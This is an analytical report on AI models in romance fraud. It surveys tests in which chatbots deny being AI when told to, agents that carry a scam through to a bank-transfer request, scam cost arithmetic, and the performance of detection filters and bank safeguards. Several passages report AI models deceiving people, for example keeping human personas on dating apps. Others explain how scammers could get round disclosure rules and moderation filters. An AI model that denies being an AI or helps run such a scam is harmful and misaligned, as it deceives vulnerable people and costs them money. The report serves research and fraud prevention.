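In 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions that an ordinary person might ask an online partner, such as "Are you a bot?" They asked each model every question 20 times, each time in a new session with the instructions from their seven-day trial. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. The researchers reported the problem to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025.

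Later tests of other, mostly newer models found much more disclosure, but only when nobody had told the model to hide that it was an AI. Gausen and colleagues, also from the AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of the question to six text models. Most models disclosed almost every time when acting as ordinary assistants. Giving them a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most models, and telling them not to admit to being an AI cut it to below 1.5% for all six.

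The institute's follow-up, *RealityTest* (2026), is more realistic because it uses questions that people wrote themselves. Researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries scenes from ambiguous conversations and asked what they would write or say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the responses. They were less direct in the dating scenes, where they more often asked for something like a video call, probably because asking a real match whether he is a bot could offend him.

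The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models. When given a role but no instruction about disclosure, the models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 86%. All of Google's models were among the lowest. Models disclosed less in scenes involving scams, dating or social media than in customer service.

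Researchers also tested the three best text models and the three best speech models with stronger instructions. Adding a sentence that told them never to admit to being an AI reduced disclosure rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to below 5% with this instruction, from nearly 90% when it was given no role.

| Test | No role | A role only | Told to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
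| Gressel and colleagues, three models | — | — | 0% |
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Almost 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, best three text and three speech models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

The 2025 finding therefore still largely held for the models of early 2026. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, and its successors may behave differently. Claude also followed this instruction outside laboratory tests, keeping up its human personas on the dating apps that Anthropic investigated in 2026.

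Disclosure in a real romance scam would probably be lower than these figures suggest. *RealityTest* scored only answers to direct questions, which most people did not ask even when told to find out whether they were talking to an AI. A model can turn down a video call by claiming its camera is broken, without ever being asked whether it is an AI. The wording of a question also affected the results more than the choice of model, so someone who asks indirectly or jokingly may get a different answer. The tests that included earlier conversation used at most 20 turns of it, and their effect varied unpredictably.

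Models given a professional role can hide that they are AI even when they are not told to lie. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models playing professionals disclosed that they were AI in 36.2% of their answers to questions about their expertise, compared with more than 99% when they had no such role. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. A scammer posing as a surgeon might therefore get a convincing account of a medical career without telling the model to pretend to be human.

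### Why the results conflict

Claude models behaved very differently across tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less usable help than any other model in the AI Security Institute's fraud study. Sonnet 5.5, a later version, took an advance payment from 78 of the 120 buyers in Squire's test. Claude Opus 4.6 usually told the truth about being an AI until someone instructed it not to. Changes between versions could explain some of the variation, but the researchers also gave the models very different tasks.

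An openly criminal request is the easiest to refuse, because the user has stated the purpose. When the user hides it, a model has to infer it from a series of questions that might each have an innocent explanation. In a friendly conversation under an invented name, there may be nothing criminal for the model to find, even if it reviews every message it has written. Gressel and colleagues point out that the person who eventually takes the money is likely to be a human working outside the chat.

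A model could therefore refuse every openly criminal request and still write most of a romance scam. The disclosure tests are the most relevant to the long trust-building stage, because they give the model a human persona and no evidence of theft. Squire's test lies somewhere between a disguised request and a friendly conversation, because the seller's instructions contain warning signs but do not mention a crime. Frontier models also resisted in *Cheap Date?*, which the next section covers.

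*DecepEval* (2026) compared nine frontier models under neutral conditions and with inducements to deceive. The inducements increased deception in every model, and rates were highest in long interactions. Some models that were among the more honest under neutral conditions became more deceptive than other models. With inducements, the models deceived more in medical, legal and financial situations than in software tasks where a program could check the result. A persona giving investment advice in a long private chat combines several of these conditions, although *DecepEval* did not test romance fraud.

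A test of skill can also produce a different result from a test of willingness. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI evaluation that Squire describes, one model is told that it is a con artist and another that it has just received $100. The evaluation measures how often the second model pays and how much. A low score could mean that the first model refused to act as a con artist or that it was bad at persuading, and only the refusal would be a safeguard. If the cause was poor persuasion, a more persuasive model would score higher even if its safety training were just as strong.

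No published test yet combines the features that matter most here: a romantic persona, weeks of messages, an instruction to deny being an AI, and a gradual move towards money. Such a test could use simulated victims, because it would measure the model's conduct, not people's responses. It should record when the model first discloses that it is an AI, warns the victim or declines to continue, and whether it goes on to ask for money. A model that refused all affection would get a perfect score, so researchers would also need to run the same conversations with an honest purpose, such as a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI.

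### What stricter refusal would cost

Honest users make many of the same requests as scammers. Couples without a common language need love letters translated, novelists write about swindlers, and fraud trainers explain how manipulation works. The AI Security Institute's harmless pretexts included research for a security presentation, which is a legitimate reason to ask. Some of the extra help that models gave under those pretexts would be a failure only if the user were lying.

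Even a fairly accurate model would turn away many honest people when screening requests to translate affectionate messages. If one in 1,000 of these requests came from a scammer, and the model refused 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones, it would turn away about 22 honest users for every scammer it stopped. The true proportions are unknown, and a company could improve this ratio by looking at other evidence about an account. But scammers would lose very little, since they could still use ordinary translation software. Refusing to translate affectionate messages is probably one of the least useful safeguards.

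Disclosure would inconvenience honest users much less. Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should be free to play a character but should always answer truthfully when someone directly asks whether it is an AI or a human. They distinguish this from questions about a role, so a companion could still say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but could not claim to be human. People who know they are using a companion app would have little reason to ask, and those who don't know could find out by asking. The rule would mainly interfere with stories where one character asks another whether she is human, and users could usually avoid this by making clear that the question is part of the story.

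Some legitimate projects need a model that denies being an AI. Chatterbox, which posed as a potential victim to study scammers, would have failed if it had told every scammer who asked that it was an AI. The seven-day trial also depended on concealment. Article 50 has exceptions for systems that exist only for scientific research and for some systems authorised by law to investigate crime. Providers could make similar exceptions for customers whose projects they have checked, though offenders might then try to pose as researchers.

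Gausen and colleagues tried instructing models to disclose that they are AI, but the models did so less than 25% of the time when other instructions told them to hide it. The researchers therefore suggest training models to treat disclosure as a requirement that customers cannot override, or using a separate filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI and corrects the answer. They reject a universal "safe word" that would force any model to disclose, partly because victims would have to know the word and attackers would know which word to train a model to ignore.

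Even if models always admitted to being AI when asked, a scammer could get round the rule. Simple software could intercept the question and send a prepared denial, or alert a human worker to reply. Workers who paste in messages by hand would leave out the admission. The rule would be most useful against fully automated conversations, because nobody reads each reply and the operator would have to do some extra work to intercept the question. The rule would not stop open-weight models that someone has retrained to lie.

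Providers could also train models not to request or encourage a payment while posing as a human partner. Few honest services need a model to do that, so this rule would interfere much less with fiction or translation than a ban on romantic personas. Opus's behaviour in Squire's test suggests that a model can protect someone's money without ending the conversation. Large scam operations could avoid this rule too, because they already hand the victim to senior staff before asking for money. Lone offenders who wanted the model to carry out the whole fraud would find the rule harder to avoid.

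## What a model-run scam costs and whom it pays to target

To carry out a whole romance fraud with a model, a lone offender needs one that will not refuse, can do the job and costs little. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested models on all three. They had AI agents attempt romance scams in a synthetic online environment they built, and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres.

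### From a dating site to a bank transfer

EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a test environment that connected a dating service, a social network and webmail. To complete the scam, an agent had to send an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Nineteen models made ten attempts each, and 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all with open-weight models. The closed frontier models generally stopped earlier. Very small models lacked the ability to finish, but some moderately sized open-weight models complied and finished.

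An offender would use whichever model worked best, so the overall success rate of 11% matters little to them. Each model had ten attempts, so the 21 successes must have come from at least three models. If they came from exactly three, those models succeeded about 70% of the time. A successful run cost about $0.20 in model fees. Even a model that succeeded once in ten attempts would cost about $2 per success, assuming failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

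But Francis and colleagues programmed the fictional targets to comply. The test therefore measured whether an agent could navigate several websites and stick to a plan, and gives no evidence of how many real people would pay. Real targets ignore messages, ask for video calls and take months to persuade, which would raise the cost.

The resistance of frontier models may also apply in fewer situations than it appears to. Francis and colleagues tested one common set-up without jailbreaks, and the task ended with a request for money, which made the purpose obvious. Claude stayed in character on the Chinese studio's dating apps, where nobody had to ask for a transfer. Francis and colleagues suggest next testing mixed workflows, in which staff could ask for the money themselves.

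One estimate is that capable open-weight models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. This is more plausible for the conversation than for a whole operation, because the $0.20 covers only the model, and even the Myanmar division with 87% of its staff on the Hook and the Line had other costs. If the estimate compares that $0.20 with the cost of human labor, the labor would cost a little over $2. That would pay for about an hour of a trafficked worker's time, and romance fraud usually takes much longer.

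### Why insiders found trafficked labour cheaper

Insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues up to 2025 said that trafficked labour cost less than API access, which lets software send requests to a model for a fee. Published estimates suggest the opposite. *Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment in which people debated with models, cites a news report that trafficked scam workers in Myanmar receive the equivalent of about $722 a month, or $2.13 an hour. At that wage, the most elaborate persuasion method in the experiment was 119 times as cost-effective as a worker.

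That calculation assumes that a worker holds one conversation at a time. Kinetz (2026) reports in *Four days to make victims fall in love* that workers in compounds hold dozens at once, and that Koorimannil held more than 100. If a worker has 50 conversations open, an hour of his time costs about four cents per conversation. Operators also take back some of the wages they pay. Gressel and colleagues describe inflated charges that keep workers in debt, including a bill for "breathing seaside air". But the wage doesn't include what operators spend on food, beds, guards and payments for protection.

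The insiders' view is also compatible with their daily use of ChatGPT. Workers could paste messages into ordinary consumer accounts, some of them free, whereas with full automation the compound would have had to pay for every reply.

Jean Booth and her fake paratrooper exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days. Suppose a model wrote half of them, and for each reply it read 4,000 tokens of instructions and recent chat and wrote 30 tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The model would read about 21 million tokens in total and write fewer than 200,000, so nearly all of the cost would come from reading. The agent in the seven-day trial kept this cost down by reading summaries of earlier days and the latest messages instead of the entire chat.

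Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that in early 2023 GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens written, while GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many tests, costs about a fifteenth as much. The table applies these prices to a relationship as long as Booth's, assuming that reading costs half as much as writing for the first two models. The price for the cheap open-weight model is invented.

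| Writer | Assumed price | Cost of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficked worker | $722 a month, spread over 50 conversations | about $110 |
| GPT-4, early 2023 | $60 per million tokens read, $120 written | about $1,270 |
| Model at a fifteenth of that price | $4 read, $8 written | about $85 |
| Cheap open-weight model | $0.10 read, $0.40 written | about $2 |

On these assumptions, the worker was far cheaper than the model in 2023. At GPT-4.1's price, the two cost about the same, and an operator who already had trained workers would have had little reason to switch. The cheap open-weight model costs 98% less than the worker. The insiders and Francis and colleagues could therefore both be right, but about different models and years.

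These results depend on the assumptions. A worker with 100 conversations would cost half as much per relationship, and an agent that called the model several times for each reply could cost several times more. Discounts for repeated text would lower the model's cost.

Cheap models have also become more capable. Puri analyzed test scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to reach a fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also simulated the computing needs of fraud and disinformation campaigns, including phishing and voice cloning, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. He cautions that developers may tune models to do well on tests, and that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out such campaigns. *Cheap Date?* partly addresses the second concern, since some moderately sized models got as far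 as the request for money.

#### Who can afford to build the system

An offender also has to pay to set up the system. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) gives a rule for propaganda that also applies to fraud. The number of messages needed to recover the setup cost is that cost divided by the saving per message.

Suppose an agent costs $20,000 to build. A worker who earns $2.13 and sends 120 short messages an hour costs about 1.8 cents per message, while the open-weight model in the table costs about 0.04 cents. The agent would pay for itself after about 1.15 million messages. A division with 260 chat workers, each working 11 hours a day, would send that many in less than four days. One person sending 300 a day would need more than ten years.

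Large operations therefore have more reason to build their own agents. Lone offenders would do better to rent a finished tool, such as the Telegram bot that Anthropic found, or adapt free software.

### When a target is worth pursuing

An offender who cares only about money should pursue someone if *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that the person pays, *L* is the amount the offender would receive, and *c* is the cost of the conversation. Squire, whose simulated marketplace scam cost about 2.5 cents per payment, similarly argues that a model-run scam works only if tokens are very cheap, most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or the payments are large enough to cover the cost of conversations with everyone else.

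In a hypothetical scam, each victim who pays loses $2,000. If a conversation costs the offender $50, he breaks even when one target in 40 pays. If it costs $5, he breaks even when only one in 400 pays. At that lower cost, he could also break even on people who can pay only $200, as long as one in 40 of them did. Cheaper conversation therefore exposes more people to longer scams, including those who are unlikely to pay and those who have little money.

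The break-even chance depends on how much the offender keeps. If launderers and senior staff take 40% of the $2,000, the offender keeps $1,200, and the break-even chance at $5 per conversation rises to about 0.42%.

Scam workers already estimate both *p* and *L*, though not in those terms, when they screen people in the Hook. They look for signs such as loneliness and a lack of scepticism, according to Gressel and colleagues, and drop people who rarely answer.

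Using a model particularly affects whether slow targets are worth pursuing. Someone who writes once a week takes up a worker's attention and may never pay, but a model costs almost nothing to run between messages. One of Whitty's interviewees trusted a false partner who had waited more than a year before asking for money. Waiting that long is expensive for a human offender with a quota, but models could make it common.

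### Herley's argument about implausible openings

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why fraudsters tell a story that so many people recognise. Sending an email costs almost nothing. The main expense is dealing with people who reply but drop out without paying, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains. Herley calls these people false positives. An absurd opening puts most of them off before the scammer spends anything on them, and those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

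An invented example shows how the argument depends on the cost of conversation. An offender emails 100,000 people, 100 of whom would eventually pay $2,000 each if they replied. A plausible opening gets replies from 90 of those 100 and 5% of everyone else, while an absurd one gets replies from 50 of the 100 and 0.5% of everyone else.

| Opening | Replies | Payers | Result at $50 per conversation | Result at $5 per conversation |
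|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5,085 | 90 | loss of $74,000 | profit of $155,000 |
| Absurd | 550 | 50 | profit of $72,500 | profit of $97,000 |

At $50 per conversation, only the absurd opening makes money, but at $5 the plausible one earns more, so the offender no longer gains by deterring people. The number of victims who pay rises from 50 to 90, and the number drawn into a false relationship rises from 550 to more than 5,000. Most of them would lose no money, but Buchanan and Whitty found that some people who had paid nothing were still badly distressed.

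Scammers sometimes still need to screen targets even when conversation is cheap. If only 20 of the 100,000 people would pay, the absurd opening is again more profitable, even at $5 a conversation, with a profit of about $17,000 against $11,000. This fits Herley's wider finding that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them an attacker can profitably reach falls sharply.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* criticizes Herley's explanation because he had no data showing which emails succeed. Newcomers with little money may send the familiar story because they cannot afford a better one, and most of these newcomers may fail. On this view, too, models would make openings more plausible, because they make good writing affordable. A decline in absurd emails would therefore not show which explanation was right.

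Some romance fraud fits Herley's account well. A message from a film star puts off most people at once, and victims of fake celebrities tend to become suspicious within days, before taking up much of the offender's time. A "wrong number" text is more believable, so workers have to screen people afterwards.

#### People who reply in order to waste time

Scambaiters are deliberate false positives who pretend to be victims to keep offenders busy. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports on decoy bots that have held 2.5 million conversations with scammers. Spread over those conversations, 17 years is about three and a half minutes each. At $2.13 an hour, the total labour is worth about $320,000, or 13 cents per conversation. Scammers would lose much less if a cheap model answered the decoys.

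Decoys could still waste the time of a scam operation's senior staff if they got that far. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) treats the scammer as continually revising an estimate of whether the other party is a real victim, based on unreliable clues in the conversation. If both sides automate, an offender can talk to thousands of decoys but still has to work out which apparently trusting targets are worth a person's time.

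### Choosing targets with a model

Profiling is another way of screening, and cheap conversation makes it less valuable. In the example above, a perfect profile would spare the offender 4,995 wasted conversations with people who answered the plausible opening. That would save about $250,000 at $50 per conversation, but only about $25,000 at $5. But models also make profiling cheaper, so we can't tell from theory alone whether offenders will become more or less selective.

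Profiling probably remains most useful for finding wealthy people. One victim with $500,000 is worth as much to a scammer as 250 victims with $2,000 each, and takes up much less of the senior staff's time. This would fit Meta's report that scam groups were moving towards targeted approaches to the rich.

Some evidence suggests that offenders use AI to sort their targets. The fake dating agency's operators had ChatGPT compile their estimates of what each man might pay, and one software vendor advertised that it could analyse targets' emotions. Neither case shows that the sorting was accurate, and nobody seems to have published a test of how well a model can identify lonely or recently bereaved people from their profiles.

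Studies of victims give some reason to doubt that a model could usefully choose targets by their traits. Loneliness did not predict who believed a false partner, and idealisation predicted it only weakly, so even a model that measured both perfectly would make many mistakes. Recent events in a person's life might be more useful. People often write publicly about a death, a divorce or a lost job, and a model could search for such posts far more cheaply than a worker could. It is still unknown whether the people it found would be more likely to pay.

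Tailoring messages to a person is a separate use of the same information. *Tailored Truths* includes a simpler method, based on statistics, that performed about as well as people did and cost roughly a tenth of a cent per debate. Matching a human persuader therefore did not require the more expensive method, at least in a 15-minute debate. A false partner needs a different kind of personalisation, such as remembering that the victim's mother had an operation, and the details for this come up in ordinary conversation anyway.

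#### New languages

The evidence that models let scammers work in more languages is stronger than the evidence on profiling, because chat workers already routinely use ChatGPT to translate. With translation, an operation can target people in another country without finding workers who speak their language.

People in a new country might also be more likely to pay at first, because those who have rarely received a fluent message from a foreign scammer may have had fewer warnings and less practice at spotting scams. This advantage would shrink as more offenders arrived. The offender also has to pay for accounts that look local and a way to receive the money. Cryptocurrency makes cross-border payment easier, but many potential victims have never used it and would need help to buy it.

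Better translation mainly changes whom scammers can reach. A scam compound in Myanmar can now write to an isolated person in Portugal as easily as to someone in Ohio, though the person in Portugal may be no more vulnerable than before.

### What cheap conversation does not make cheaper

If conversation makes up half of an operation's costs, cutting its cost by 90% saves 45% overall, and making it free would save 50%. If it makes up a quarter, the 90% cut saves 22.5%. No scam compound's full accounts are public, so the true share is unknown.

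#### Accounts and bans

Accounts could easily cost more than the conversations held on them. If a scammer buys an identity for $70 to $100 and the platform bans the profile after 50 conversations, the identity adds $1.40 to $2 to the cost of each one. That is seven to ten times the $0.20 that a successful run cost in *Cheap Date?*. If the ban comes after ten conversations, the identity adds $7 to $10 to each. On these figures, faster bans would hurt a model-run operation far more than higher token prices would.

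Meta found hundreds of thousands of mass-produced accounts, which suggests that not all accounts are that expensive. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports that Human Security warns AI is greatly lowering the barriers to running scam phone farms, in which one operator controls many phones. The company sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the claim is plausible. Models also repeat themselves less than workers who copy from a script, which makes it harder for platforms to link accounts by their wording.

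#### Skilled staff

An operation that brings ten times as many people to the Sinker stage still has the same number of senior staff to take their money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep running this stage even as the earlier ones are automated, because it requires them to improvise, read emotions carefully and respond quickly to resistance. The agents in *Cheap Date?* asked for the money themselves, but nobody in the simulation resisted.

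Operators might respond by having models handle someone with $200 from start to finish while experienced staff concentrate on people with large savings. This is speculation, but if it happened, the number of reports would rise and the typical loss would fall. British figures moved in those directions in 2025, though changes in reporting could also explain that.

#### Moving the money

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* reports that offenders use job offers as well as romance scams to recruit the owners of mule accounts, which are used to pass on stolen money. Models can help with the recruiting, but each account can receive only so much before the bank becomes suspicious, and 450 payments of $200 are more work to collect and hide than one payment of $90,000. The poorest targets are therefore less attractive than they would be if conversation were the only cost.

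#### Victims' attention

Offenders also compete for the same people. If ten operations write to one widower, they are all after the same savings, and he may grow more suspicious with each new stranger who writes. A single operation that cuts its costs can ignore this, because its extra messages barely add to the number he receives. But when every operation cuts its costs, each conversation is less likely to end in a payment. Offenders would then spend some of what they save per conversation on holding more conversations for every victim who pays.

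## Tests of detection and of efforts to interrupt a scam

Even when conversations cost almost nothing, an offender still has to send messages through a messaging service and collect money through a payment system. The companies that run these services can look for fraud in the messages, the account's behaviour or the payment. Most published tests examine the messages. Their results range from complete failure to near-perfect detection, largely because researchers tested the software on very different material.

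### Filters that judge one message at a time

A moderation filter scores messages for harmful content, separately from the model that wrote them. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Sending victims' real chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered a week, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and three specialists in these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers ran every turn through each filter and counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged at least one turn.

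| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gressel and colleagues report a headline detection rate of 0% because they judged every flag on the romance-baiting dialogues to be a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter had flagged as harassment a message that fondly teased someone about being awkward.

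That filter flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, but a difference in length is a simpler explanation than an ability to detect scams. A week-long dialogue has 210 to 350 turns, and an error in about one of every 1,300 turns would flag about 19% of dialogues that long by chance. The ordinary chats may have been much shorter.

The filters had little to detect because the dialogues covered only the Hook and the Line and ended before anyone asked for money. In addition, two of the tools check for abuse rather than fraud. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its filter, lists 13 categories covering harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on committing crimes. These might cover a request for help running a scam, but not a scammer's affectionate message. Llama Guard does cover financial crime, which probably explains why it caught nearly all the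 tax scams, with their threats and deadlines.

The test is therefore good evidence that these filters won't interrupt a model while it builds trust. It doesn't show whether filters would interrupt the Sinker, where a filter that covers fraud would have more signs of it to detect.

Developers can still use OpenAI's filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a version from September 2024 with the same 13 categories. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as a direct replacement for version 3. Llama Guard 4 can read the earlier conversation but judges only the latest message. Developers can write their own categories, so they could add one for a persona who steers a new partner towards an investment. Nobody appears to have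 published a test of whether that works.

### Reading the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that tracks a conversation over time and looks for fast intimacy followed by talk of money. A request to move from the dating app to a private one is another sign. Honest couples do all of these things, so detection has to depend on their combination and order.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a system that checks conversations for signs of a scam. After the first three messages, a model summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level. It checks again every five messages if it found no threat and every two if the threat is high. Other components verify links, phone numbers and email addresses. Because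 the system keeps a running summary, it doesn't have to reread thousands of messages at each check.

The detector flagged all 83 conversations in a public collection of romance fraud, with a median first alert at the sixth turn. But all of them were fraudulent, so a program that flagged everything would have done equally well. The early alerts also suggest that many of these scammers gave themselves away quickly, which a patient offender would not do. A second test is more informative because it mixed eight kinds of scam with legitimate conversations. The detector classified 97.8% of the 278 conversations correctly and raised four false alarms in 150 legitimate ones (2.7%). It missed one romance-baiting chat.

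Performance depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), five models monitored 240 AI-generated scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of the scams and in one legitimate conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, intervened in none of the scams, while the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 19 of the 60 legitimate conversations. Claude's false-alarm rate is still quite uncertain, since one error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

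Software is worse at predicting when the request for money is coming. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11,573 conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau and tested whether software could tell that a scam was about to reach its final stage, such as a demand for payment. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the best trained classifier scored 83%. A rule that only counted turns scored 78%, and four general-purpose language models with no special training scored 63% to 70%.

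When Sun and colleagues set each method to raise false alarms on 10% of turns, the best method warned about two turns ahead on average. A turn is a step in the victim's own summary, so two turns could be an hour or a month. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

A simpler approach is to let people ask a chatbot about a suspicious conversation. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes one that uses GPT-4o to sort messages from the LINE app into the stages of Whitty's model. Users can submit part of a chat or describe what has happened. This avoids scanning everyone's conversations, but it mostly helps people who already have doubts.

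### How many alerts would be right

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because most conversations are honest. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 are fraudulent and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are correct.

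Adnan and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. At that rate, fewer than 0.4% of alerts would be correct, even from a detector that missed nothing.

An alert is much more likely to be correct if the software examines only conversations that already look suspicious, such as those in which a stranger with a new account asks to change apps and later mentions an investment. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the share of fraudulent conversations changes.

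| Fraudulent conversations | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |

The lower rows are somewhat optimistic because the detector would wrongly flag honest conversations more often when they look suspicious.

Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks on an honest friendship would produce at least one 63% of the time. The true figure would be lower because errors tend to recur in the same conversations, but frequent messaging still creates many chances for a false alarm.

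How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. An app could show a short private note when the evidence is weak and suspend accounts only when it is strong. But if 99 notes in 100 are wrong, people will learn to ignore them.

### Privacy and encryption

Much of a romance scam takes place in chats that the platform can't read. WhatsApp accounted for 54% of the apps that scammers suggested to Chatterbox, the decoy system run by Spokoyny and colleagues. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the people in a chat read the messages, so a detector would have to run on the user's phone, or the user would have to share the conversation. Google has offered on-phone scam detection in its Messages app since 2025.

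A scam detector that runs on a phone needs a small model. Adnan and colleagues used open-weight models so that nobody would have to send private chats to an AI company. But their main text model has 671 billion parameters and would have to run on a server, whose operator would still receive the messages. Of the two small models in *Beyond Detection*, one missed every scam and the other disturbed nearly a third of the honest conversations. Small models trained for this task might do better.

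Training a scam detector raises a privacy problem because the best examples are real conversations. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own messages and shares only the resulting changes. Its system also talks to scammers on the user's behalf. Stricter safety settings exposed less personal information but shortened conversations, which made scams harder to detect.

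Federated learning does not resolve the broader objection to scanning, which is that software installed to detect fraud could later be used to detect something else, such as political speech. A tool that users choose and can switch off is much easier to defend than compulsory scanning.

Platforms can also find signs of a scam in account data, without reading messages. The scam accounts that talked with Chatterbox had a median age of about 60 days and a median of 18 followers, while following 304 others. Many honest new users probably have similar accounts, and Spokoyny and colleagues had no comparison group, so these signs are better for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding which to ban.

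### Warnings on dating and messaging apps

Dating apps have to act early, since scammers usually ask to move to another platform within the first few dozen messages. An app can show a warning when someone suggests this, and it can later tell users that it has removed an account they were writing to. The later notice may be more useful, because deleting a dating profile doesn't end a conversation that has already moved to WhatsApp. Unlike general advice about scams, the notice also gives the user information about a specific person.

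There is little public evidence on whether such warnings reduce losses. Adnan and colleagues found that people reported more trust in their detector and more confidence in themselves after trying it, but the study had no control group and measured attitudes, not behaviour. The extra confidence could do harm if the detector had missed the scam. A platform could get much better evidence by showing a warning to a random half of the users who qualify for it, then comparing how many in each group later report a loss. Warnings might still not help someone like Jean Booth, who kept paying although she largely knew the truth.

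### Payment delays and refunds

A bank can intervene even when the customer still believes the relationship is real. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. The delay gives staff time to call the customer and might weaken the sense of urgency the offender created.

Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, developed software that follows what a customer says during a call and identifies the kind of scam involved. They trained it on scam reports from the public, then tested it on 1,115 customer-service conversations from an industry partner. It identified the broad type of scam 84.4% of the time and was much better than GPT-5.4 at identifying the exact scenario.

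This could help staff ask better questions, but it does not show how many honest customers a bank would delay or how much money the calls would save. The software also depends on what the customer is willing to reveal. Romance fraudsters often coach victims to give the bank a false reason for the payment, and a victim who wants to protect a partner may do so.

Refund rules give banks a financial reason to detect and interrupt scams. From 7 October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator required banks and other payment firms to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning.

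Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies if a vulnerability, such as a recent bereavement or a brain injury, affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from that scam. But the bank has to know about the vulnerability, and ashamed victims may not disclose it.

The rules leave large gaps for romance fraud because they exclude international transfers and payments to an account that the customer controls. In romance-baiting, victims often send money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange before passing it to the fake platform, so their bank may owe them nothing. The cap also means that the British victim who lost £2.66 million would have recovered at most about 3% of it, even if every payment had qualified.

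Where the rules do apply, the regulator's early figures showed firms returning more than four-fifths of the losses covered. In the United States, a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle refunded victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

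It is less clear whether refunds prevent fraud. British reports of romance fraud rose in 2025, after the refund rules took effect, but more victims may have reported it because they hoped to get their money back.

### Letters to likely victims

Police can sometimes find victims from payment records alone. In Project Sunbird, which began in 2013, police in Western Australia looked for people sending money to West African countries associated with romance fraud. The state's consumer protection agency then wrote to the likely victims. Officials reported that most people who received a letter stopped sending money.

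That result is encouraging, and one of the few reported for any intervention against romance fraud, but it probably overstates the effect of the letters. Some recipients would have stopped sending money anyway because they had run out or discovered the fraud. Others may have switched to a payment method that the police were not watching. An agency with more names than it can handle at once could send the letters in random order and compare people who have received one with people still waiting.

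The letters may work better than public campaigns because they concern the recipient's own payments and come from an official body. They will also reach some people who are supporting relatives abroad, so they need careful wording. Cryptocurrency has made this kind of search harder, but the FBI's Operation Level Up takes a similar approach to cryptocurrency fraud.

### Decoys that collect account details

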